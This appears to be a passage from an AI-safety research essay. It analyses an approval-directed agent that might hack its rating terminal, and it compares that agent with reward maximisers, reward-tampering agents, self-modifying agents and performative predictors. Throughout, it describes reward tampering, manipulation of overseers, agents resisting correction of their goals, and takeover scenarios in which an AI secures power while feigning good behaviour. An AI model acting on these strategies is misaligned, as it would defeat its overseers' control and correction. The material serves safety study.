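Economists have also described beliefs that support the behaviour they predict. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) study a person who compares what she gets with what she expected, and who minds a loss more than she enjoys an equal gain. They define a personal equilibrium as a plan that she would want to carry out if she expected to carry it out.

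Their example is a shopper who values a pair of shoes at $1. She gives gains and losses a weight of η, and a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. Buying and not buying are both personal equilibria at any price from (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) to (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). If η is 1 and λ is 3, that range is $0.50 to $2.

At a price of $1.20, a shopper who expects to buy gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 from buying. Not buying feels like losing the shoes and gaining the money, which gives her −3 + 1.2 = −1.8, so she buys. If she expects not to buy, not buying gives her 0. Buying would add an unexpected gain of shoes and an unexpected loss of money to the −0.2, for a total of −0.2 + 1 − 3.6 = −2.8, so she doesn't buy. An unstable balance point also exists where she expects to buy with about 64 per cent probability, and it plays the same role as Arthur's 0.4.

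The cause is different, since the shopper's expectation changes how the outcome feels to her, while Arthur's changes who he thinks will rate him. But Kőszegi and Rabin give the shopper a rule for choosing between equilibria, which Arthur lacks. Because she can make any plan she would carry out, they suppose she picks the one with the highest expected utility, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. At $1.20 she plans not to buy, since 0 is better than −0.2. The same rule would be bad for Arthur, because it would lead him to plan to hack. In the toy case he expects 1.0 if he is going to hack and 0.8 if he isn't.

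Some car dealers promise a very low price and raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of buying. The trick can backfire if the new price looks too bad beside the old one. Someone who wanted Arthur to seize the terminal could try something similar by persuading him that he was going to seize it.

A personal equilibrium requires the person to predict her own behaviour correctly in every situation she might face. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition. Each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, but those beliefs have to be right only about moves that actually happen. A player may be wrong about what others would have done in a situation that never arose, and nothing the player sees will correct the mistake.

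If the players are Arthur's selves on successive days, this describes an Arthur who never hacks. Hugh can rate actions that Arthur didn't take, so Arthur can learn what Hugh thinks of HACK without hacking. But he never sees what ratings he would enter at the terminal himself, so he might go on believing indefinitely that his later self would blame an escape when in fact it would praise one. If he instead escapes because he wrongly expects praise, his later self's low rating will correct the mistake, but only after the escape.

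According to Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), play can remain in a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless people test their beliefs by experimenting enough with actions they would not otherwise take. For Arthur, the relevant experiment would be to escape. He is unlikely to try it out of curiosity, because he always takes the highest-rated action and never accepts a lower rating now to learn something for later.

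Arthur might instead work out what his later self would do. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study players who use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict moves they have never seen. Arthur knows that his later self will follow the same rule he does, which is more than most players know about an opponent. In the three-day example, this settles Tuesday's choice once he knows how his model would guess on Wednesday. When there is no last day, both praise and blame remain consistent, however many later selves he applies the rule to.

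## How does this differ from wanting to maximise reward?

When a reader likened Arthur to one-step AIXI, Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways, by being the action taken and by changing how the rater gives ratings. A reward maximiser counts both effects, whereas Arthur counts only the first.

To state the difference, let V(r, a) be the rating that rater r gives to action a. Christiano does not use this notation.

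Reward maximiser's score for a = the sum, over possible raters r, of P(r | a) × V(r, a)

Arthur's score for a = the sum, over possible raters r, of P(r) × V(r, a)

P(r | a) is the probability that r will be the rater if Arthur takes action a, so it varies with the action. P(r) is Arthur's overall probability that r will be the rater, and he uses the same value whichever action he is considering. In the toy case, P(r) is p for hacked Hugh.

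### Three cases

Christiano illustrated the distinction with an action, X, that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and another, Y, that Hugh always rates 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would ordinarily give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, then after X he would give them 0.7 and 0.8. A one-step reward maximiser gets 0.7 from X and 0.6 from Y, so it takes X. Arthur expects 0.5 + 0.2p for X and 0.6 + 0.2p for Y, where p is now his probability of taking X. Y leads by 0.1 whatever p is, so he takes Y and gets 0.6, although X would have earned him 0.7.

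X might be a compliment that puts Hugh in a good mood even though he would rather Arthur got on with the work. The same reasoning applies to actions that put Hugh in a bad mood. Suppose a question from Arthur irritates Hugh so much that he lowers every rating by 0.2, but Hugh still thinks asking is 0.1 better than guessing. Arthur would ask the question, whereas a maximiser would guess.

The toy case is the second comparison. There one-step AIXI always hacks, while Arthur hacks only if p is above 0.4.

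Arthur can also hack when a reward maximiser would not, so he is not simply a more reluctant maximiser, as the first two cases might suggest. In a third case, which is this text's own arithmetic and not Christiano's, hacked Hugh rates HACK at 0.7 instead of 1.0, and the other three numbers stay the same. One-step AIXI now compares 0.8 with 0.7 and doesn't touch the terminal. Arthur expects 0.8 − 0.7p for NULL and 0.2 + 0.5p for HACK, so he hacks if p is above 0.5. He then receives 0.7, when he would have received 0.8 for doing nothing.

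This hack reduces Arthur's reward, so he has no instrumental goal to hack in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but he does it anyway. The usual explanation of reward tampering therefore doesn't fit this case, and proving that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper would not be enough to rule out the self-confirming loop.

In the third case, the outsider must promise one-step AIXI more than the 0.8 that Hugh gives for NULL to get it to hack. Arthur responds to the gap between the outsider's two ratings, so adding the same amount to both doesn't affect him. If the outsider entered 0.3 for HACK and 0 for NULL, the threshold would be 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and an Arthur who was sure he would hack would do so for a rating of only 0.3. Christiano thought that external actors were Arthur's main remaining vulnerability.

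### Would Arthur manipulate Hugh?

In the reader's example, an argument would convert Hugh to alien values, and the agent can either SHOW it to him or WITHHOLD it. Suppose that Hugh, before reading the argument, gives a reward of 0.2 to SHOW and 0.8 to WITHHOLD, and that the converted Hugh gives 1.0 to SHOW. One-step AIXI shows him the argument because 1.0 is more than 0.8.

The reader didn't specify how the converted Hugh would rate WITHHOLD, and we can't predict Arthur's choice without that rating. If the argument simply makes Hugh generous, he gives WITHHOLD 1.0 as well. Arthur then expects 0.8 + 0.2p for WITHHOLD and 0.2 + 0.8p for SHOW, where p is his probability that he will show the argument. WITHHOLD is higher for every p below 1, and the two tie at p = 1. If the converted Hugh would give WITHHOLD 0.5, Arthur shows the argument once p is above about 0.55. If Hugh would give it 0,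 the threshold is about 0.38.

So the reader was right that Arthur might manipulate Hugh, but wrong that his reason would be essentially the same as one-step AIXI's. One-step AIXI manipulates to get a high rating, whereas Arthur would do it only if he expected the rater to prefer manipulation to honesty. Christiano accepted that this could happen if Hugh, or somebody who had displaced him, approved of the manipulation.

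However, Christiano didn't think the distinction was a major protection against such attacks. He relied more on keeping the set of actions small and on asking how Hugh would rate an action if it were not taken.

### When Hugh rates only what Arthur did

Christiano's reply to the reader depends on ratings of actions that Arthur did not take. These ratings were optional in the original essay, but Christiano wrote in the exchange that his proposal requires them.

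Suppose Hugh rates only the action that Arthur took. When Arthur chooses NULL, Hugh is still at the terminal and enters 0.8. When Arthur chooses HACK, hacked Hugh enters 1.0. The record never contains Hugh's 0.2 for HACK or hacked Hugh's 0.1 for NULL, because those actions and raters never occur together.

A system trained on this record to predict the rating after each action will predict 0.8 for NULL and 1.0 for HACK. These are the numbers that one-step AIXI compares, and the system chooses HACK. It also prefers the compliment in Christiano's first example, since X earns 0.7 and Y earns 0.6. Of the two formulas, it has learned the one with P(r | a).

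The loop also disappears, because the system no longer needs a belief about its own next action. In the third case it would leave the terminal alone, no matter what anyone had led it to believe it would do. Rating only the chosen actions therefore replaces a self-confirming belief with an ordinary incentive to tamper.

Even if the system has never hacked before, it could learn from milder actions, such as compliments, that some actions improve the ratings by changing the rater, and then generalise. Until it has such evidence, its estimate for HACK is a guess based on Hugh's ratings of other actions. A more elaborate model could keep separate estimates for the missing entries, as Arthur's does, but the record would never contain the evidence to correct them if they were wrong.

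This matters in practice because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent reward only for what it did. MONA is a partial exception to the usual long-horizon version because it trains the agent to maximise the sum of two rewards at each step, as David Lindner explained on AXRP. The instantaneous reward mostly depends on outcomes and is often zero for an intermediate plan, while the approval reward covers the plan's long-term effects. An agent that maximises this sum is more like one-step AIXI than like Arthur. Decoupled approval, by contrast, collects ratings for an action sampled independently of the one the agent takes.

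### Why a capable reward maximiser tampers

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that maximises the rewards it actually observes a standard reinforcement learning agent. They analyse it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. For a standard agent, one such path goes through the state of the world, as the designers intend. Another goes through the reward function that will be in place at the next step, so the agent can increase its reward by tampering with that function.

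In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that allows tampering, two numbers on tiles within the agent's reach set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. Each number flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. At the start, the numbers mistakenly reward rocks, but if the agent passes a tile representing the user, both take their intended values. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect every rock and diamond.

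An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and falsify its inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Ring and Orseau's argument about a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations, including its reward. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists. If the agent decides to use the box, it expects an average reward of at least P, because a working box delivers 1 at every step. If it decides not to, it expects at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward for honest work when there is a box. Using 1 − P for the second term generously assumes that honest work would earn 1 if there were no box.

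The box is certain to look better to the agent once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 for r = 0.6. This threshold resembles Arthur's, but P is a probability about the world, and the agent can push it towards 1 by exploring. Once the agent has found the box, it uses the box, whatever it originally expected. Arthur can't learn the correct value of p by exploring before he acts, because p concerns his own choice. Ring and Orseau wrote their arguments formally, but Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

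Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue more broadly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that tampering is the optimal policy for a reward maximiser with the intelligence to plan it and the means to carry it out. They rely on a formal result from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), whose assumptions they call mild. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the 2022 paper as a limiting-case analysis of an advanced agent that intervenes in the provision of its own reward.

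Reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing the world in ways the mechanism measures. But a general-purpose AI's reward is a value in a computer's memory, and the computer is part of the world. Suppose the AI has earned reward by satisfying many different requests. It could conclude that satisfying requests brings reward. If it understands how its training works, it could also conclude that reward comes whenever a high value appears in a certain memory location. The second conclusion explains all its past successes equally well, and it suggests a way to get the maximum reward at every step, even when a request is too hard. Bengio and colleagues consider this the correct generalisation for such an agent, which could reach it without ever having tampered during training.

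After an agent tampers with its reward, its operators could still switch it off or undo the change. An agent that wants maximum reward for as long as possible therefore has reason to secure its power supply and spare parts, and to behave well until a takeover is likely to work.

Bengio and colleagues compare this agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When the cub grows up, it realises that it can take the fish from its trainer's hands. The comparison works only if the AI wants the stored number itself, as the bear wants fish. An agent that wanted diamonds in the goal area would get no diamonds by overwriting a memory location. The argument shows what follows if training produces a reward maximiser, but not whether training does produce one.

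Much of the danger also comes from the long horizon. One-step AIXI maximises only its next reward, so it has no use for a secure power supply after that. Arthur already has the insight that makes the maximiser dangerous, but he has no reason to enter a rating himself unless he expects a rater who would favour it.

### Agents that judge by their current reward function

An agent can know how to tamper with its reward function and still have no reason to do it. According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber (2007) may have been the first to encounter reward tampering, while designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, was to have the agent judge imagined futures by the reward function it has now. At time k, a standard agent adds up the rewards that each later reward function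 will assign, whereas a current-reward-function agent adds up the rewards that the function at time k assigns to the same later states.

Suppose an agent's present reward function gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. The agent could bring in two diamonds, or rewrite the function to give +1 for rocks as well and then bring in two diamonds and two rocks. A standard agent compares the resulting rewards, 2 and 4, and tampers. A current-reward-function agent scores the second plan by its present function, which gives 2 − 2 = 0, so it brings in only the two diamonds. Changing the function can't improve the plan's score, because the agent uses the function that was in place before it acted.

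Such an agent may still contradict itself over time. If someone changes its reward function from favouring rocks to favouring diamonds, it may move rocks into the goal area before the change and move them out afterwards. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and distinguish agents that take it into account from agents that ignore it.

Imagine that the present function is a mistake, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A route past the user leaves time to move three objects, while a detour leaves time for only two. An agent that takes its future selves' aims into account foresees that the user will correct its function, after which it will move three diamonds. By its present function that is worth −3, while two rocks are worth +2, so it takes the detour and never receives the correction. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if its present function would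 govern all its later actions. It expects to move three rocks on the route past the user, for +3, and takes that route. The user corrects it on the way and it ends up moving diamonds, which is what the designers wanted. (The numbers are made up, but the two agents behave in the same way in the original grid.)

The agent that ignores time-inconsistency gets the right result because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour, whereas Arthur's predictions about his own behaviour may be perfectly accurate and still lead him to the wrong results.

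The claims about both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it assigns rewards to states of the world, not to reward functions. Without the first assumption, an agent might change its reward function to persuade others that it is inclined to cooperate. For the agent that considers time-inconsistency, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, since otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it, and the agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no such goal.

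Which is better depends on whether the designers care more about protecting the function from accidents or being able to change it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the common learning algorithms SARSA and Q-learning may differ in this respect, with some variants of SARSA taking time-inconsistency into account and Q-learning ignoring it.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

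*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves related results about how three kinds of agent behave if they can make any change to themselves at any time. Each agent has a utility function, which scores the history so far and takes the place of a reward function. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever.

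A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. For this agent, replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while an agent that kept its original function and averaged 0.6 per step would get 6.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its present function, but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself. It therefore sees no reason to submit or avoid any self-modification command, so it may damage itself by accident.

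A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. The chess agent would predict that a successor with a constant utility of 1 would gain nothing by winning and so would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its successors acting optimally by the original function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a successor would do worse by the original function after even one possible next observation, choosing that successor lowers the agent's present score, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice of successor.

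Hibbard had already proved that never modifying the utility function is optimal under certain assumptions. But his proof doesn't rule out other optimal policies that do modify it, and his result also holds for ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, even one that breaks ties arbitrarily. However, it applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a successor might still behave badly in a situation that its predecessors' choices rule out.

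The realistic agent corresponds to the current-reward-function agent that takes its future selves' aims into account, and it has the same drawback. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. It might also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if either lowers its expected utility. The ignorant agent closely resembles the one that ignores time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues treated its indifference as a hazard in 2016, because the agent might break itself, but in the 2021 work that indifference is an advantage because it lets a user make corrections.

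The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the inputs. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Perfect optimisation is another condition. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best by some small amount ε. They found that such an agent's worst-case loss can grow exponentially as it modifies itself, up to a limit, because of discounting. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a loss at step t seems small from the start but is 1/γ^(t−1) times larger when measured from step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is about 0.1 by step 23 and reaches 10, all the value there is to lose, by step 67. Most agents may do far better. Agents that optimise perfectly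 but have slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount rates don't deteriorate in this way.

### Where Arthur fits

Arthur judges actions by the ratings someone will give later, as a standard reinforcement learning agent does. But like a current-reward-function agent, he doesn't count an action's effect on the ratings used to judge it. The loop requires both features, because Arthur has to forecast ratings that depend on his own choice and then treat them as fixed while he chooses. In the toy case, a one-step agent that used future ratings and counted its effect on them would hack without consulting any belief about itself. An agent that used Hugh's present ratings would leave the terminal alone.

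The table shows how each design scores its options and what incentive results. The rows for current-reward-function agents depend on the assumptions described above.

| Design | How it scores an action | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and standard reinforcement learning | Total future reward, as given by whatever process is then in place | Tampers whenever tampering raises the total |
| One-step AIXI | The next reward, including the action's effect on the rater | Tampers if a single action brings a higher reward |
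| Hedonistic agent | Future utility, judged at each moment by the function it will then have | Replaces its function with one that always returns the maximum |
| Arthur | Expected rating, with the same forecast of the rater for every action | Hacks if p is above the threshold, even if this lowers his rating |
| Current-reward-function agent that considers its future selves' aims | Future states, judged by its present function, with later actions following later functions | Protects its present function, including from correction |
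| Current-reward-function agent that ignores its future selves' aims | Future states, judged by its present function, as if that function governed all later actions | Neither changes its function nor protects it |

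## Can the loop start without a drive to take control?

Here, a drive to take control means anything that makes HACK attractive to Arthur even when he is certain that Hugh will enter the ratings. Arthur has no such drive in the toy case, because his rule adds no value for holding the terminal. HACK can look better to him only if his expectation about his own action raises p above 0.4.

According to some theories of rational choice, what a person ought to do given her beliefs sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. Hare and Hedden call this feature Decision Dependence in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*.

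Christiano was therefore right that Arthur needs no intrinsic incentive to take over. But that doesn't explain why p would ever be above 0.4. If Arthur starts with p at 0.1, he chooses NULL, which gives him even less reason to expect that he will hack the next time.

### Sources of the starting belief

Arthur's self-model needs a prior even if he has never acted. If it assigns equal probability to every available action, then with two actions p is 0.5 and he hacks. Adding a third action that both raters treat exactly like NULL lowers p to one third, and he leaves the terminal alone. His first decision could therefore depend on how the designers happened to divide up his options.

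An Arthur built on a language model would instead take his expectations from text, including text about machines like him. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give an example of a model inferring who was writing. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and, when prompted to name the author, answered "an AI writer". The researchers take this to mean that the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. The evidence is weak, since the model answered "Sophia" when the same prompt came at the top of the article, and OpenAI's later training may have taught it to identify itself as an AI.

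They expect the tendency to grow for two reasons. AI systems will write more of the text on the internet, and the better a piece of work is, the more likely an AI produced it. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990 and by a computer in 2022. A model could also predict what a malign AI would do without any examples of one, because it only needs to represent such a system as possible.

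To see how this might affect p, suppose Arthur thinks that a science-fiction machine would hack half the time and a careful human assistant 5 per cent of the time. If he is 70 per cent sure that he resembles the machine, p is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.37, and he chooses NULL. At 80 per cent, p is 0.41 and he hacks. These figures are made up, and experiments would be needed to test whether such text changes what trained systems do. Arthur might also read that AI systems crave power and conclude that he must too, which would raise p even if he had no such craving.

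Arthur could also use his own record to estimate the chance that he will hack. One simple way is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event at (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k occurrences in n trials. With no history, the estimate is one half, which is above the threshold, so Arthur hacks on his first day. If something stops him that day and he chooses NULL, the estimate falls to one third, which is below the threshold. After ten days without a hack, it is about 0.08. Four hacks in ten days would bring it to 0.42, which is high enough to keep the loop going.

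Past tampering can sustain the belief in this way, but it can't explain the first hack, which would need another cause, such as a fault, a random trial during training, or a security test that Hugh ordered but the self-model recorded as an ordinary hack.

### The outsider who rewards help

Christiano considered external actors the main remaining vulnerability in the takeover case, though he worried more about whether approval-directed parts would form an approval-directed whole. An outsider might displace Hugh and then approve of whatever helped to displace him. The outsider can affect Arthur's choice without changing Arthur's expectations about himself.

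Let HACK now mean helping the outsider, and suppose that help always works. Let e be the probability that the outsider takes the terminal even if Arthur does nothing, and h the probability that Arthur helps. The chance that the outsider ends up entering the ratings is then

e + (1 − e)h.

The outsider gives the same ratings as hacked Hugh, so Arthur helps when the total probability of getting those ratings is above 0.4. If e is 0, he has to be more than 40 per cent sure that he will help. If e is 0.2, he has to be more than 25 per cent sure. If e is 0.5, he helps even if he began certain that he wouldn't, because he expects 0.60 for HACK and 0.45 for NULL. NULL is then no longer a fixed point.

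The outsider doesn't need to be able to take the terminal alone. If he bluffs and Arthur believes him, Arthur's help gives him the control he claimed he would have anyway. He also has little reason to break a promise of high ratings, since he loses nothing by entering them.

The danger extends beyond Arthur's design when many systems face the same choice. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent receive ratings from one terminal, and the outsider takes it over only if at least half of them help. One copy's choice almost never changes the outcome, so a one-step reward maximiser would use nearly the same forecast of the rater for both actions, as Arthur does. It would help once it thought the takeover more than about 40 per cent likely. Treating the rater as fixed is a mistake for a single Arthur but almost correct for one copy among a hundred. A rumour that the others are about to defect could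 be enough to make the copies help, much as a rumour can start a run on a bank.

### How deliberation settles the matter

The halfway rule was a crude picture of how Arthur's belief might change as he deliberates. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a continuous process, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives a simple version of his model. The agent's probability for an act changes at a rate proportional to that act's expected utility minus the alternative's. Deliberation stops when the agent is certain of one act or when the two acts have equal expected utility.

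For Arthur, the difference between the expected ratings is 1.5p − 0.6. If the constant of proportionality is 1, his belief therefore follows

dp/dt = 1.5p − 0.6 = 1.5(p − 0.4).

p moves away from 0.4 at a rate proportional to its distance from 0.4, so that distance grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.46 units of time. If p starts at 0.5, he becomes certain that he will hack after about 1.2 units. Starting from 0.41, this takes about 2.7 units. If p starts at 0.39, he becomes certain that he won't hack after about 2.5 units. Once p is below 0.4, only new information could lead him to choose HACK, and a small piece of news matters most when p is close to 0.4.

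Khan applies the model to problems such as Death in Damascus, where the act is only evidence about the state of the world. But HACK changes that state by replacing the rater.

This also makes it hard to place Arthur's rule among the standard theories of rational choice. Khan describes evidential decision theory as weighting each outcome by P(state | act), and causal decision theory as weighting it by P(state). If the state is who gives the ratings, Arthur's formula looks causal and the reward maximiser's looks evidential. But Khan presents David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, in which a state must describe how outcomes depend on the agent's actions, such as "if Arthur hacks, hacked Hugh enters the ratings; otherwise Hugh does". A causal decision theorist who wanted high ratings would compare 1.0 with 0.8 in that state and hack, whatever they expected themselves to do. Neither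 theory recommends Arthur's calculation, so a designer could not defend it by appealing to either.

### Do predictors look for prophecies that fulfil themselves?

Arthur's self-model is a predictor whose forecast affects the outcome it predicts. If training pushed such predictors towards self-fulfilling forecasts, it could produce the starting belief without giving Arthur any interest in the terminal.

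Some predictors do have such an incentive. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that is rewarded for accurate forecasts of share prices. It could predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the system, the company quickly goes bankrupt, and the system gets full reward. In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns from questions whose correct answers are already known, so its predictions can't change them. A system trained this way is never rewarded for making its predictions come true, and according to Everitt and colleagues, it continues to act as if its predictions had no effect once it is in use.

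A more ambitious argument held that a system trained only to predict could end up behaving like an agent. In one example, a model forecasts what a camera in an AI laboratory will see, and the staff read its forecasts. Bob suspects Alice of plotting against him and consults the model. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, so the model might output whichever led to events that were easier to predict. In the most extreme version, it would find a speech that made everyone who heard it behave in some simple and terrible way.

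This argument's author later withdrew it. Suppose the model gives 70 per cent to forecast A and 30 per cent to forecast B, both self-fulfilling, and B leads to events that are easier to predict. The outcomes it learns from will then occur in the same proportions, so training won't change them. The model gets better at predicting the details of A, but it doesn't switch to B. Its final forecasts depend on its starting proportions and its bias towards simple patterns.

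The learning method makes a difference. If developers tried many settings of the model at random and kept the one with the best score, they would favour models that chose the easier future. Reinforcement learning on the score could do the same. Gradient descent on prediction error only moves each forecast a little towards what happened. In the discussion of the argument, a critic described a similar procedure that starts with a forecast of 0.5. Each step moves the forecast 1 per cent of the way towards the answer its own simulated outcomes support. The forecast rises to 0.505 and eventually to nearly 1, even though another stable forecast would have scored better.

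Hubinger and colleagues are less reassuring about what happens after training. Old data contain no cases in which the model's forecast changed the outcome, or in which it should have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't favour either considering this influence or ignoring it, so it is unclear how the model will generalise. If it does consider its influence and is optimising for accuracy, it has an incentive to choose forecasts that are both stable and likely to come true. They think this is dangerous because very predictable worlds are not generally good for people. People might also make a forecast come true even if they dislike the outcome. If a trusted model predicts a fall in the stock market, each shareholder is better off selling, though all of them would have preferred a rise.

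A self-model of this type might favor the hacked world. Suppose that an Arthur who expects NULL still hacks 5 per cent of the time by accident, while an Arthur who expects HACK always carries it out. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, in the first case and 0 in the second. A self-model that selected the most accurate prophecy would therefore select HACK, even if it had no drive to raise its ratings or take control.

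A forecaster that tries to maximize its score may not settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study scoring rules that reward honesty as long as forecasts don't affect events. When they do, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes once the report is out. In their simulations, the gap was often more than 5 to 10 per cent. When a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules whose highest-scoring reports are arbitrarily close to self-fulfilling. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

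### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Banks and other users of predictive models often retrain them when the data change, which raises the question of where repeated retraining leads.

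A model can be good in two ways. A stable model predicts the data that its own use produces at least as well as any other model would predict those same data. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces.

A simplified version of their coin example, with illustrative numbers, shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when someone publishes a forecast f, and the forecaster's loss is the squared error. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.1875. A forecast of about 0.833 has a slightly lower average loss, 0.1833, even though it overstates the true chance of heads, which is then about 0.767. The higher forecast makes the coin less random, which reduces the loss by more than the overstatement increases it.

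Someone looking for a stable forecast compares forecasts while holding the coin's behaviour fixed, just as Arthur compares actions while holding the rater fixed. Someone looking for an optimal forecast also takes into account how each forecast would affect the coin, as the reward maximiser does with its actions and the rater.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast in this example. A forecaster who begins at 0.5 sees heads 70 per cent of the time, moves to 0.7, then to 0.74 and 0.748, and approaches 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any start, if

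ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when εβ/γ is below 1. A similar result holds for models that take one gradient step at a time, with a stricter limit on ε.

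When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecaster alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An Arthur with reversed preferences would behave the same way if he retrained his self-model on each day's choice.

For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The original toy case violates this badly, because a tiny change in the forecast that takes p past 0.4 can switch Arthur from never hacking to always hacking. The toy case also has two forecasts, 0 and 1, that retraining would leave unchanged, whereas the theorem guarantees exactly one when its condition holds.

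Suppose instead that Arthur's choice responded gently to his belief, so that he hacked with probability 0.1 + 0.5p. Then ε is 0.5, and the starting belief no longer affects the long-run result. From 0.9, retraining gives 0.55, 0.375 and 0.2875, and from 0 it gives 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. Both sequences approach 0.2. Arthur would then hack one time in five, which is still unsafe, but no starting belief would lead him to hack every time in the long run. The loop depends on a sharp response to the self-model as well as on the belief itself.

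Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model found by retraining is close to the optimal one when the loss is strongly curved and varies only moderately with the data, and the model has little influence. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general. That gap is bad for a bank, but it may protect Arthur, because the self-fulfilling belief with the higher rating is HACK, at 1.0 against 0.8, and retraining on his own behaviour doesn't search for it.

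### Could training supply a real drive?

So far, we have assumed that training produces Arthur as designed. It might instead produce an agent that wants high ratings and considers its influence on the rater when choosing actions. Such an agent would have a reason to manipulate the rater even without a self-fulfilling prophecy.

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Arthur also fits the definition, since his whole job is to predict the rater and act on the prediction. Unlike the dangerous cases, he ignores his effect on who the rater is. Good behaviour under Hugh wouldn't show whether an agent ignores this effect.

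Researchers disagree about which kind of reward-seeker training favours. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders argues that training will most likely produce agents that want reward within the current episode, because reinforcement learning favours them. Agents that want reward beyond the episode might survive if the pressure against them is weak, or if they behave well in training to protect their goals. Redwood Research describes "return-on-the-action seekers", which optimise for a single action and might be less likely to take over, but are just as useful in typical cases. Such an agent is roughly one-step AIXI, and it would still hack in the toy case. The incentive to influence people may also be wider than the incentive to tamper. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models people whose preferences can change, and concludes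 that current alignment techniques give agents incentives to influence those preferences.

Revising rewards late could strengthen such a drive. Some researchers expect developers to routinely revise rewards long after the event, because later information makes them more accurate. An agent trained this way learns to take actions whose reward is high after all revisions. It might then accept low rewards for a while if it expected to take over the data centre and edit the recorded rewards.

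Approval-based training is supposed to avoid this, because the agent has no reason to look beyond the rating of its present action. In a long online exchange, one critic argued that the protection is mostly an illusion. For any approval function M there is an ordinary reward function under which a far-sighted agent would choose the same actions. If γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step, that reward is

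R = M(current action) − γ × M(best next action).

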